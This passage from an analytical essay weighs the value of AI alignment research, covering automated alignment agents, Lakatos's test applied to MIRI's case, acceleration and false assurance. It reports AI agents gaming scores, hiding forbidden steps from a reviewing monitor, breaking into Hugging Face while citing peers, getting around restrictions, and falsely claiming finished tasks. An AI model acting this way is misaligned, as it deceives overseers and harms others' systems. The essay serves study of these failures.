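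The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems. The improvements also appeared on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In nearly all cases, they also appeared in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the results did not generalise in this way.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one of seven problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was hardly fair. Each person had one attempt and couldn't see any results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have benefited from luck.

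In a further trial, a weaker Claude model spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Training on the roughly 2,400 examples it chose raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released version scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. Both scores cover only the ten problems.

Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in some it tried to hide a forbidden step from the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as results came from cheating.

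The study is good evidence that researchers can reduce a failure once they can measure it. The July incidents were harder in almost every respect, since they came from much more capable models that worked for days and sometimes together. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may appear only in work of this length, which makes each experiment slow and expensive, and that nobody can train against a failure that has no test. They didn't check whether the improvements survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is the most important omission for today's agents, because developers use that kind of training to make them persistent.

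If the results hold up, they also change which research is worth paying a person to do. An agent's work cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers earned $150. Extra people would probably add little by fixing well-understood failures, and more by finding new ones and working out how to measure them.

### Critics who would put the effort elsewhere

Someone can accept all this evidence and still think that changing the models shouldn't be the main focus. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it by fairly ordinary means. They oppose policies that make sense only if superintelligence is coming. They prefer making society better at withstanding and recovering from whatever goes wrong, which they call resilience,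 because it is useful under many forecasts.

They also doubt that developers can make a model safe by changing only the model. A model that writes a persuasive email often has no information about whether the user is advertising shoes or stealing passwords. In such cases, the better defences are email filters and the security of the people and companies that receive the message.

AISI's incident gives them considerable support. A cautious maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in a secure environment. Neither needed to know anything about the model's goals. But AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance. At Hugging Face, the agents did get in. When the OpenAI agent got around its restrictions in September, a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training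 run continued for about another two and a half hours.

Some simple arithmetic shows how the two approaches fit together. If *N* is the number of tasks that AI agents carry out, *p* the chance that an agent attempts something harmful on a task, and *d* the share of attempts that other defences stop, the expected number of harmful incidents is:

*N* × *p* × (1 − *d*)

With ten million tasks, a *p* of one in 100,000 and a *d* of 90%, the expected number of incidents is 10. Halving *p* through better alignment reduces this to 5, as does raising *d* to 95%. Doing both reduces it to 2.5. If the defences already stop 99% of attempts, halving *p* prevents only half an incident on average. Alignment research is therefore less valuable when defences are strong, but it still prevents some incidents unless they are perfect. This calculation assumes that *d* stays the same, but an agent that looks for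 ways around the defences will reduce it.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence attacks the idea of alignment more directly, making three claims.

Großmann argues that alignment is ill-defined. People disagree about values, and their values change, partly because of AI itself. If we call a system misaligned whenever it causes harm, the word doesn't explain the harm. He imagines that an AI invented the transformer in 2000 and that everyone was happy with the result. If transformers later did great damage, then by that definition we would have to say the AI had been misaligned all along.

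He also argues that nobody can guarantee alignment, even with an agreed target. Computer scientists have proved that checking simple properties of a neural network can be intractable in the worst case, and that no procedure can always give the right answer for sufficiently general programs. Monitors miss some problems, and training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Even a very small failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions of times.

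Finally, he claims that alignment would not be enough, because well-behaved systems can do harm together or through their effects on institutions. For example, predictive policing software may send more police to an area, where they observe more crime, which leads the software to send still more police. A small hacking group might also break into an unfamiliar target with the help of AI explanations that are each acceptable on their own.

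The claim about definitions is a weak objection to work on present failures. The recorded reasoning of OpenAI's agents shows that they knew they shouldn't break into another company, and they didn't need a complete theory of human values to know it. The claim about guarantees is sound but limited, and Großmann grants that worst-case proofs don't rule out success in restricted settings. Engineers can't prove that an aircraft will never crash, but they still make crashes rarer. His point about large numbers is better, but by the arithmetic above it is also a reason to keep reducing *p*.

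The July attack fits his last claim best. METR thinks the agents together reached milestones that agents of similar ability probably would not have reached alone, and one agent said it continued partly because its peers were already taking part. Tests on one model at a time could easily miss this. The attack isn't a clear example of aligned agents going wrong as a group, though, because many of them had independently started looking for ways to cheat.

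Großmann calls alignment research "an important form of risk control" and wants laws, institutions and monitoring alongside it. He disputes the belief that somebody will solve alignment once and for all, and quotes MIRI's view that the world should stop developing AI until that happens. If he is right, that halt would never end, and society would have to prepare for imperfect AI in any case.

### From present systems to superintelligence

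The evidence so far justifies a good deal of work on present systems, even for someone who is sure that superintelligence will never exist. It does not by itself justify the whole field. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The attack makes it more credible that a stronger AI would also pursue the wrong things, but whether research on today's models would help with that AI is a separate question.

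One reason for doubt is that people can still check today's results. Chen and colleagues could score every method on tests that they trusted. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when nobody can check the research that AI agents do to align their successors. It sets aside the possibility of sabotage. Much of this research consists of vague tasks with no agreed way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Humans and agents could miss the same errors, and developers would then switch on the next system, wrongly believing it was safe. Success on ten measurable problems is little evidence about this danger.

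If progress is as continuous as Shah and colleagues assume, work on present systems also helps make much stronger ones safer. But their assumption is a forecast, so an argument that relies on it is no longer based on present benefits alone.

Research aimed only at superintelligence is in a weaker position. Let *B* be the good a project does on systems short of superintelligence, *P* the chance that superintelligence arrives, and *D* the difference the project would make if it did. The value of the project is *B* + *P* × *D*. With made-up numbers:

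- Work on present systems: *B* = 3 and *D* = 2, so its value is 3 + 2*P*.
- Work aimed only at superintelligence: *B* = 0 and *D* = 10, so its value is 10*P*.

If *P* is zero, only the work on present systems is worth anything. The superintelligence project does better once *P* is above 0.375. If the July incidents persuade a funder that present failures are more serious, and *B* rises from 3 to 5, that threshold rises to 0.625. Evidence of trouble with today's AI can therefore make research on superintelligence a worse use of the next dollar, unless the evidence also raises *P* or that project's *D*. Supporters of MIRI's mathematics can't count the benefits of training from human feedback as benefits of MIRI's work.

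Some research could be useful both for today's AI systems and for more powerful ones later. Before its investigation at OpenAI, METR had called on companies to record incidents of this kind and study the worst ones in depth. METR wanted to know what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them, The Decoder reported. An answer would help developers repair the agents they sell now. It would also be evidence about Pope's claim that training gives developers a great deal of control over what an AI wants. Whether that claim is true matters much more if AI becomes too powerful to correct.

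## When is a programme correcting its errors, and when is it explaining them away?

Since 2001 Yudkowsky and his colleagues have changed their minds about how people will build AI, who will build it and whether neural networks matter. They still conclude that superintelligence will destroy humanity unless somebody first solves a very hard problem. People revise their claims both when they learn from their mistakes and when they want to protect a favourite conclusion. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell the difference.

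### Lakatos's test

Lakatos's colleague Karl Popper thought that scientists should reject a theory once an observation refutes it. Lakatos replied that good scientists often don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives two of his examples. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's mechanics, but kept Newton until Einstein offered something better. Copernicus's followers had a bigger problem. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearest stars should seem to shift over the year, but nobody detected the shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published.

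Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes. In his account, a programme is a series of theories with the same *hard core* of central claims. The core rarely predicts anything by itself. Newton's laws don't tell an astronomer where a planet will be tonight until he adds assumptions about masses, positions and speeds. Lakatos called these extra assumptions the *protective belt*. If H is the core, A the belt, and O an observation that follows from both, a failed prediction leads to this argument:

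- If H and A are both true, we will observe O.
- We do not observe O.
- Therefore H and A are not both true.

Logic doesn't determine whether to give up H or A. Scientists working in the programme keep H and change A, for example by proposing an unknown planet whose gravity could explain an odd orbit. Lakatos thought this was reasonable as long as the programme was *progressive*, meaning that its revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. A programme is *degenerating* if its revisions predict nothing new, or if the new predictions keep failing.

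A prediction counts as new only if people who held a rival theory, or no theory, would not have expected it. Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to work out when and where a comet would return, and it did. Lakatos used Marxism as his example of degeneration. Marxists predicted that workers would become poorer and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised country. When both predictions failed, they explained the failures afterwards, for example with a theory of imperialism to account for rising wages.

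Lakatos thought that programmes could be progressive to different degrees and that a degenerating one could recover. His test therefore measures how well a programme is doing now and can't show that its core is false.

### What changed in the case for AI risk

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, presents an argument for general readers that Yudkowsky worked out mostly between 2005 and 2008. Clara Collier, who worries about superintelligent AI herself, reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk in *More Was Possible* (2025) and thought it was a step backwards. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, answered her in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025).

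Harms used another reviewer's summary to set out the book's central points, which are a good guide to what its defenders treat as the core:

- Superintelligence is possible, and somebody will eventually build it.
- People don't understand AI well enough to give it human values.
- An AI trained to be competent will develop goals of its own, and these won't match ours.
- Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power and remove threats.
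- People get only one chance to align an AI that is able to take over the world.

Much of the belt around these claims is different from what it was:

| | Earlier version | Version Harms defends |
|---|---|---|
| How people make AI | Programmers write it | Developers train networks they don't understand |
| Rapid self-improvement | Central to the argument | Fairly likely, but not needed |
| Number of superintelligences | One | One or many |
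| How its goals go wrong | They leave out something people value | They look right in training and turn out very different elsewhere |
| Outcome | Extinction | Extinction |

Yudkowsky has admitted that he was wrong about neural networks. He has also explained that the book says little about an AI with all but one or two human values because he thinks present methods are too crude to get that close.

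Lakatos would allow all these changes. Collier objects that none of them affected the conclusion. She says that in 2006 Yudkowsky thought programmers would write AI by hand, and expected it to end up with alien values because its values would change suddenly as it improved itself, and that he now expects alien values because nobody can control what a trained network learns. She also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of using facts about current AI when these help their case and relying on pure reasoning when they don't. For example, they cite "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot that flew into a jealous rage at a journalist in 2023, as a sign of how strange AI can be. Collier replies that developers have since made such open hostility very rare.

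Harms remembers the old argument differently. He says the main problem was that nobody knew how to write down the right values, or a procedure that would find them, and that unstable goals were never the whole difficulty. But Yudkowsky estimated in 2013 that keeping an AI's goals stable was nine tenths of the work. Collier may have overstated how sudden the change was supposed to be, but she is right that unstable goals were once a large part of the argument.

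### Does the argument need a sudden jump?

Collier mainly objected that the whole book depends on an intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky and Soares mention in two sentences and never defend. AI has improved fairly predictably as developers have used more computing power and data. It has spent years between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, a range Yudkowsky once expected it to cross in almost no time. If progress is continuous, Collier argued, people will have more than one chance to get alignment right.

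Harms answered that the book's argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable, an AI that takes over the world, they deliberately made it unable to improve itself much until after humans had lost control. Harms also pointed out that continuous progress can be fast. The scenario *AI 2027* extended existing trends and still ended up with an intelligence explosion.

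He thinks people have only one chance because failure would be permanent. If astronomers discover a killer asteroid late, people may get only one attempt to deflect it, however much they already know about spacecraft. Practising on weaker AI helps in the same way that knowledge of spacecraft does, but the problem is easier.

In the comments under his essay, Collier conceded that she should have been more careful with her wording. Her drafts had distinguished between an intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff and other kinds of discontinuity, but she had published the most extreme version, which she agreed was inaccurate. The review now refers to fast takeoff.

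She still defends the narrower claim that the book's argument needs a radical break between the first AGI and the systems before it. Sable's developers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight. In that time it becomes able to escape, wants to do so, and works out how to take over within months. If Sable is a new kind of mind, Yudkowsky and Soares need to explain why such a mind would appear so abruptly. If it only does more of what earlier models did, people should be able to learn from those models' failures how to contain it.

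Defenders mostly argued that Sable continues current trends in AI. One compared the technical advances in the story to those that separate GPT-4 from GPT-5, and said that current models already look for ways round obstacles. Another gave an example of how a safeguard could fail without any jump in ability. An overseer with no sense of humour, checking an honest model's thoughts, will misread them if the model begins to use sarcasm, even if the model is no more intelligent than before. This is a good answer to the claim that gradual progress keeps old safeguards working, but it shows only that they could fail, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares say that they will.

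Collier also doubts that every misaligned superintelligence could take over, since that depends on what people and other AIs can do to stop it and on practical obstacles such as the slow experiments needed to develop a biological weapon. Another critic in the discussion didn't expect that people would have to get any single system right. He compared AI to genetically engineered humans who become a little more capable each generation and gradually take over the important jobs, without anybody ever creating "the superhuman". A defender replied that people might lose the ability to change course long before any AI obviously took control. If so, people might have many chances to learn as AI gradually progressed, but no clear sign of which chance was the last.

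*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Jakub Kraus, 2025) makes much the same objection as Collier. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that methods tested on safe AI may fail on dangerous AI, just as a spacecraft tested only on Earth may fail near Mars. Kraus thinks they don't make clear why they expect such a sharp divide between the two. He suggests they may have in mind something like the gap between chimpanzees and humans, but considers such a jump far from certain.

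By the end of their exchange, Collier and Harms were closer than their essays suggest. Collier said she would agree with a book claiming an unacceptably high chance that everyone will die. Harms agreed that Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't shown extinction to be certain. Without a sudden jump, the case for danger remains plausible, but the conclusion that everyone dies is much harder to reach.

### When new reasons replace old ones

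The complaint that people keep the conclusion and change the argument predates the book. Garfinkel, in a 2018 talk, and Tom Sittler, in a 2019 essay, observed that the arguments for AI risk were shifting. Changing your reasons can be a proper response to evidence, as the usual defence says, but losing a reason should normally lower your confidence unless something else has raised it.

Suppose a disaster could happen in either of two independent ways, with a 40% chance through a sudden takeoff and a 20% chance through a gradual loss of control. The total risk is:

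1 − (0.6 × 0.8) = 52%

If new evidence reduces the chance of disaster through a sudden takeoff to 10%, the total becomes:

1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28%

Someone who still says 52% must now put the gradual route at about 47%. That may be right, but they should be able to say what they learned that more than doubled that figure.

One of Collier's critics offered an explanation of this kind. In the original argument, the difficulty was keeping an AI's goals stable as it learned to think better, and preventing flaws in its learning from distorting its conclusions. Careful design might have been enough, which is why MIRI worked on agent foundations. Deep learning adds a second difficulty, because a trained network may not learn the goals its developers wanted, and keeping its goals stable is still a problem. On the critic's account, the evidence did change Yudkowsky's conclusion by making him more pessimistic.

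This looks less like an excuse because he raised the concern before deep learning succeeded. In 2013 he was already wary of choosing an AI's behaviour by trial and error, which is largely how developers now train agents. He said something like the present method would be more dangerous, even though he didn't expect it to win.

Deep learning also brought good news, such as models' unexpectedly early grasp of language and everyday morality. Collier and Pope both count it in the networks' favour that they learn from human writing. A fair revision has to weigh this good news as well as the new layer of difficulty. The critic who described the two layers remembered Yudkowsky calling deep learning a small piece of good news and a large piece of bad news, but couldn't find where he had said so. Without a record of how he weighed the two, outsiders can't easily check whether the revision was reasonable.

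### Has the revised version predicted anything new?

The best candidate comes from the discussion of Harms's essay, where a defender of the book wrote that a more capable model would get round its safeguards if that were the only way to solve its task. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 broadly confirmed this, and it was far more serious than the defender's example of cheating on coding tests.

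By Lakatos's standard, though, the prediction wasn't very new. Models had already been caught cheating, and many researchers who reject MIRI's conclusion expected the cheating to continue. Another participant in the same discussion, however, expected this kind of cheating to mostly become less of a problem before AI was superhuman. The July attack is some evidence against that forecast, but one incident can't show whether the problem is shrinking over time.

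Other observations fit the critics' views better. Collier had written that when AI acted against people's interests, its motives hadn't been very alien. The July agents' motives were easy to understand: they wanted to pass a test and help their peers. Kraus had complained that in the book's story nobody does real safety testing on Sable and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped a planned release because of its own safety tests. The fixes that Chen and colleagues reported still worked on somewhat larger models, as people who expect continuity would predict, though those models were far from superintelligent.

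MIRI's central claims have gained little support from new, confirmed predictions that its rivals wouldn't also have made. On a strict reading of Lakatos, its case for near-certain extinction is therefore closer to degenerating than to progressive. The broader claim that capable AI may pursue something its developers didn't intend has done much better, but most of MIRI's critics within AI safety also accept it.

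Defenders can object that nobody can safely test a prediction of extinction, but people can test what the same theory predicts about earlier events. In Harms's example, an astronomer who calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth can use the same calculation to say where it will be next week, and anybody with a telescope can check. Yudkowsky and Soares confidently predict extinction but make few predictions about how AI will develop before then.

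### What to ask of the next revision

Keivan Navaie, of Lancaster University, has proposed rules that would make such claims easier to check. His *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out eight principles for research that claims to make AI safe. He wants people to examine every safety claim as though it were false, because a mistake could be catastrophic. Several of the practices he recommends also work for warnings, although it would be strange to treat a warning as though it were false.

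He asks researchers to publish their hypotheses and plans before they have results. In the dispute over a sudden jump, both sides could say how likely a safety method that works on today's models is to work on the next generation. Suppose someone who expects gradual progress says 90% and a pessimist says 60%. Each success favours the gradualist by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 to 1, and each failure favours the pessimist by 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 to 1. After three successes and one failure, the pessimist is slightly ahead, because 1.5³ / 4 ≈ 0.84. But a pessimist who says only that the method will fail "eventually" can't be proved wrong, so deserves little credit when a method does fail.

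Navaie also wants researchers to say what would prove them wrong and what should make them reconsider. One defender of the book called its conclusion fairly obvious unless people learned something new and surprising, and thought that what they had seen of language models so far didn't qualify. An oversight method might qualify if it kept working through several generations of models, including models that had a real opportunity to escape. People who expect gradual progress should also say how many safeguards would have to fail suddenly before they gave up on improving them step by step.

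The last thing to look for is a clear statement of what a claim doesn't cover. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no exceptions, but in the text Yudkowsky and Soares limit the claim to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding. Harms thinks this limit misses the point, because what matters is how good alignment research will be when somebody builds a superintelligence. He is right, so a useful version of the claim would include how much better the research has to get.

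Researchers often state the limits of their work without rigorously testing its claims. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainty, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that do could still be as high as 28%, the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval. He also scored eight influential papers on whether they gave a structured account of their assumptions, possible failures and what would prove them wrong, and all eight scored zero. Navaie rated the ten papers alone and did most of the scoring of the other eight, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that following his rules leads to better research.

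## Could the research do harm if its forecasts are wrong?

Research based on a wrong forecast can waste money and time, but it could also leave people worse off than if nobody had done it. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, counts AI safety research among "robustly positive" actions, which are very likely to help across a wide range of possible futures, because it lowers existential risk and is unlikely to backfire. He doesn't say the same of speeding up AI so that it arrives before other dangerous technologies. He also warns that overlooking one important consideration can turn a helpful action into a harmful one.

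McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and perhaps 90% or more if nobody had ever worked on alignment. He expected each further year of research to lower the risk by about one percentage point. These guesses leave out any effect research might have on when superintelligence arrives and how willing people are to switch it on.

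### Acting on a wrong theory

In 2012, Karnofsky imagined that the Singularity Institute had succeeded in building a vastly superhuman AGI and had written a formal argument that its utility function was Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He estimated that if the institute then switched the AGI on, there was an over 90% chance that the outcome would be as bad as one caused by an Unfriendly AI.

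He admitted he had no tight argument for this figure, but he quoted a comparison with cryptography by Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often took part in these debates. Cryptographers sometimes prove that a scheme is secure and later discover that the proof is wrong, or that their definition of "secure" left something out. They still make such mistakes after decades of practice, which the designers of a first AGI would not have. Karnofsky added that programmers might specify their values correctly without foreseeing that those values lead to catastrophe. The AGI might also learn about the world in a flawed way, and people might not notice until it had changed the world a great deal. His underlying point was that complex plans usually fail when people can't test and correct them along the way.

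Karnofsky acknowledged that this alone shows only that the theory can't reduce the risk very much. His claim that the institute was increasing the risk also relied on his view that it encouraged people to build agents when tools would be safer.

The best reply is to ask what would happen without the theory. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a careless team will launch an AGI whatever anyone else does, with a 95% chance of disaster. Otherwise, cautious developers wait for a tested design with a 10% chance of disaster. If Karnofsky is right that a "proven" design fails 90% of the time, the total risk is:

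- Nobody uses the theory: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 52.5%
- Only the careless team uses it: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 50%
- The cautious developers also trust it and stop waiting: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 90%

A bad theory does great harm if it reassures careful people. It can help a little if only reckless people use it, but they are the least likely to do so. Karnofsky pointed out that a programmer who ignores ordinary caution in a race for power has no reason to slow down for Friendliness theory.

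Studying the problem can also make careful people more cautious, as seems to have happened at MIRI. It never found a theory it trusted enough to build an AGI on, and it now campaigns against anyone building a superintelligence. Karnofsky's argument is strong against launching an AGI based on an untested theory, but much weaker against doing the research.

Karnofsky's own alternative, experimenting with tools first, also has a weakness. An AI could hide bad behaviour during tests, so the feedback he wanted could be misleading. He later described this problem on his blog, Cold Takes, where *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls it "the Lance Armstrong problem", after the cyclist who hid his use of banned drugs.

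### Speeding up AI

Many alignment researchers hoped to make AI safer faster than they made it more capable. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, thinks they mostly did the opposite. In *What just happened?* (2026), he describes how work that people justified on safety grounds helped the three leading companies:

- **OpenAI.** Amodei pushed to scale up the company's language models from GPT-1 to GPT-3, partly because he thought alignment research needed stronger models. Other researchers built WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, on the reasoning that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Someone on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".
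- **DeepMind.** Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had come from OpenAI, persuaded his new colleagues to take language models seriously. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, the company's first large one. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, which Ngo considers important for the later Gemini models.
- **Anthropic.** The company's first paper presented a general language assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing the assistant in order to have something to align.

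Ngo is confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't have great power, though he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He also concludes that "alignment research", as people now use the term, is no longer robustly good, which contradicts McAleese.

By McAleese's figures, research that brings superintelligence forward even slightly could cancel its own benefit. If each year of research lowers the risk by one percentage point, superintelligence arriving a year early raises the risk by one point. A team that does a tenth of the field's useful work lowers the risk by 0.1 points a year. If a year of its work also brings superintelligence forward by one month, that adds 1/12 ≈ 0.083 points and the team still does a little good, but two months would add about 0.167 points and the team would do net harm.

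Some researchers defended speeding up AI development by forecasting that an "overhang" could make AI improve very suddenly. An overhang is a stock of resources, such as cheap chips or unexploited ideas, that nobody has used yet. If sudden improvement is the main danger, using up the easy gains early may be safer. Christiano, for example, thought it would be significantly better if training transformative AI cost $10 billion than if it cost $1 billion.

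Ngo replies that work done earlier usually lets people do more later, especially if AI progress compounds, as Christiano himself has argued. The overhang argument works only if something else stays scarce, and safety researchers have found reasons to expand one supposed bottleneck after another. Chips were the best remaining candidate for a bottleneck, but many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which a chip shortage wouldn't prevent. Ngo doesn't expect one, but thinks people who do can no longer use the overhang argument to defend the earlier acceleration.

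Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* gives an example of an overhang that slowed progress while it lasted. For a few years, only a small group of people around the game AI Dungeon knew that language models do better when they write out their reasoning. AI companies began training models to do this only after the trick became widely known.

Defenders have several replies about what would have happened otherwise. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue, without human feedback. Ngo doubts this, partly because Microsoft's Sydney, which he says had no such feedback training, behaved erratically. Another researcher, discussing his retrospective, suggested that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards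 it. In that case, there may have been no plan with a better ratio of safety to capabilities.

Avoiding everything that might speed up AI would also hinder safety research. One defender guessed that ruling out 30% of safety topics would set the research back at least two to four times as much as shrinking the whole field by 30%, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics.

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* questions whether safety researchers could have slowed the race. In July 2024, a free model from Meta came within one point of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. A year later, xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3. An agreement among the three companies Ngo discusses would have left out Meta and xAI, both serious competitors.

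These replies make it hard to blame safety researchers for the whole race, but the researchers may still have sped it up. Ngo's best answer is that the "someone else" who would have built ChatGPT anyway was often another safety researcher using the same excuse. His evidence comes largely from his own memories and people he knows, so it shows how researchers justified their work much better than it shows how many months or years they saved the companies.

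The danger of acceleration applies mainly to research that is useful for present systems. MIRI's mathematics posed little of this danger, and MIRI also kept its research private by default to avoid helping AI companies. Withholding research can hurt the group that does it. In a comment under Ngo's post, a member of another research group recalled that in early 2023 his colleagues had several ideas for making language models more capable and chose not to write them up. He said they got almost no credit for this, and the group had trouble keeping people and raising money.

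### False assurance

Research can also do harm by convincing developers that a dangerous system is safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues consider how developers might estimate the probability that their next AI isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Developers can't safely give the AI a chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to combine indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

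Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that the next AI is safe, but that all share an assumption about how such systems work. Some made-up numbers show how misleading this could be. Suppose developers start with a 50% chance that the AI is dangerous, and each paper makes "safe" twice as likely relative to "dangerous". If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, so the risk is about 0.1%. But suppose that, after reading the papers, the developers should still give the shared assumption a 20% chance of being wrong, and that the papers are worthless if it is. The risk is then:

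0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 10%

This is about 100 times the first estimate, although none of the experiments contains a mistake. Another hundred papers based on the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

Such errors may be harder to find when AI agents do the research. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people miss. An agent may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to check for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Copies of the same agent are likely to miss the same errors, and they can write far more papers than people can read carefully. Some of the errors agents make now are easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished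 in 29% of samples.

Other sciences have recovered from widely shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to recover, because the first clear evidence of a mistake could be the disaster itself. Karnofsky had the same worry even about a proof that 100 experts had checked.

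Reassuring results already affect what some people do. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Moving effort elsewhere is sensible if they are right, but if they are wrong, progress on the easier problems has drawn people away from the harder ones.

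A mistaken safety assessment does direct harm only if it changes a decision. Good tests can stop a release, as OpenAI's did in September 2026, but a mistaken report adds no direct danger if the company would have released its AI anyway. The danger is greatest at companies that would have waited without the report, just as Karnofsky's imagined proof is most dangerous when careful people have it.

### Money, people and credibility

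Even harmless research uses money and people that could do good elsewhere. In 2012, Karnofsky thought that withholding donations from the Singularity Institute would probably serve its mission better than giving, although he saw a stronger case for it having some funding than for it having as much as it did. More recently, a commenter quoted in *The AI people have been right a lot* couldn't name a breakthrough from MIRI or Redwood Research and thought, much like Steinhardt, that companies would do such work anyway.

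The field was too small to have wasted much in total. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* cites an old estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers, when perhaps 100,000 or more people worked on machine learning. If all 300 had wasted their time, the loss would have been serious for their donors but small for society. The loss also depends on what the researchers would otherwise have done. One commenter under Ngo's post said he could probably earn ten times as much by making AI more capable. If he took that job, no other charitable cause would gain a worker.

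Forecasts that put AGI too far away can also lead funders to spend too little on safety while there is still time for it to help. One critic complains that as late as 2020, Open Philanthropy seemed to rely on an estimate by Ajeya Cotra that put AGI about 30 years away, and that such late dates influenced what it funded. McAleese notes that by 2022 Cotra had moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040.

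Forecasts of disaster that fail can also damage credibility. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes Ngo as saying that machine learning researchers rejected ideas about alignment partly because its supporters treated informal arguments as far more decisive than they were. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each of ten disasters a 10% chance should expect nine of them not to happen, and people who count only the misses may ignore the tenth warning. But a forecaster who gave probabilities can at least show that the misses were expected, which someone who called disaster certain can't do.

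### Plans that fail gracefully

In the discussion of his first retrospective, Ngo defended MIRI by saying that its plan "failed gracefully". A plan fails gracefully if it does little damage when its premises are false. MIRI's first step was to develop a theory of agents, instead of spending a lot of money and computing power on systems nobody understood. If the theory didn't work, there would be no system to switch on. If it did, Ngo thought, MIRI would understand agency better and could reconsider what to do next.

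Wei Dai doubted that the plan was so harmless. He said MIRI had intended for a small team, with perhaps only one philosopher, to build a Friendly AI that would repeatedly improve itself. He thought a larger grant from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have funded an attempt. When Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016, Wei Dai cited its statements from around 2013, the lack of a clear retraction, and a former MIRI researcher's account that MIRI had been recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. Some readers thought he overstated how well the plan described MIRI's strategy.

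Both claims can be right because they concern different stages of the work. If a mathematical programme fails and its researchers know they haven't found the theory, as happened at MIRI, the failure does little harm. It could be catastrophic if they wrongly believed they had found the theory and went on to build the AI. Funders could keep such a programme safe by paying for the mathematics and requiring a separate decision, involving outside experts, before anyone builds anything.

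A company that builds frontier AI to make it safer is harder to justify. Its main premise is that somebody less careful would otherwise build the same systems at about the same time. If that is false, the company has sped up the race, and it can't take back the techniques and investment it has helped to spread. Ngo argues that Amodei's work at OpenAI helped create the race that Anthropic later joined. Anthropic's defenders answer that it has done valuable alignment research and that a leading company worried about AI takeover is likely to support efforts to pause. Ngo also credits Anthropic with not releasing its Claude chatbot before ChatGPT appeared. These benefits may outweigh the harm, but a company has to keep up with its competitors to provide them, so it can't easily stop if it begins to doubt its premise.

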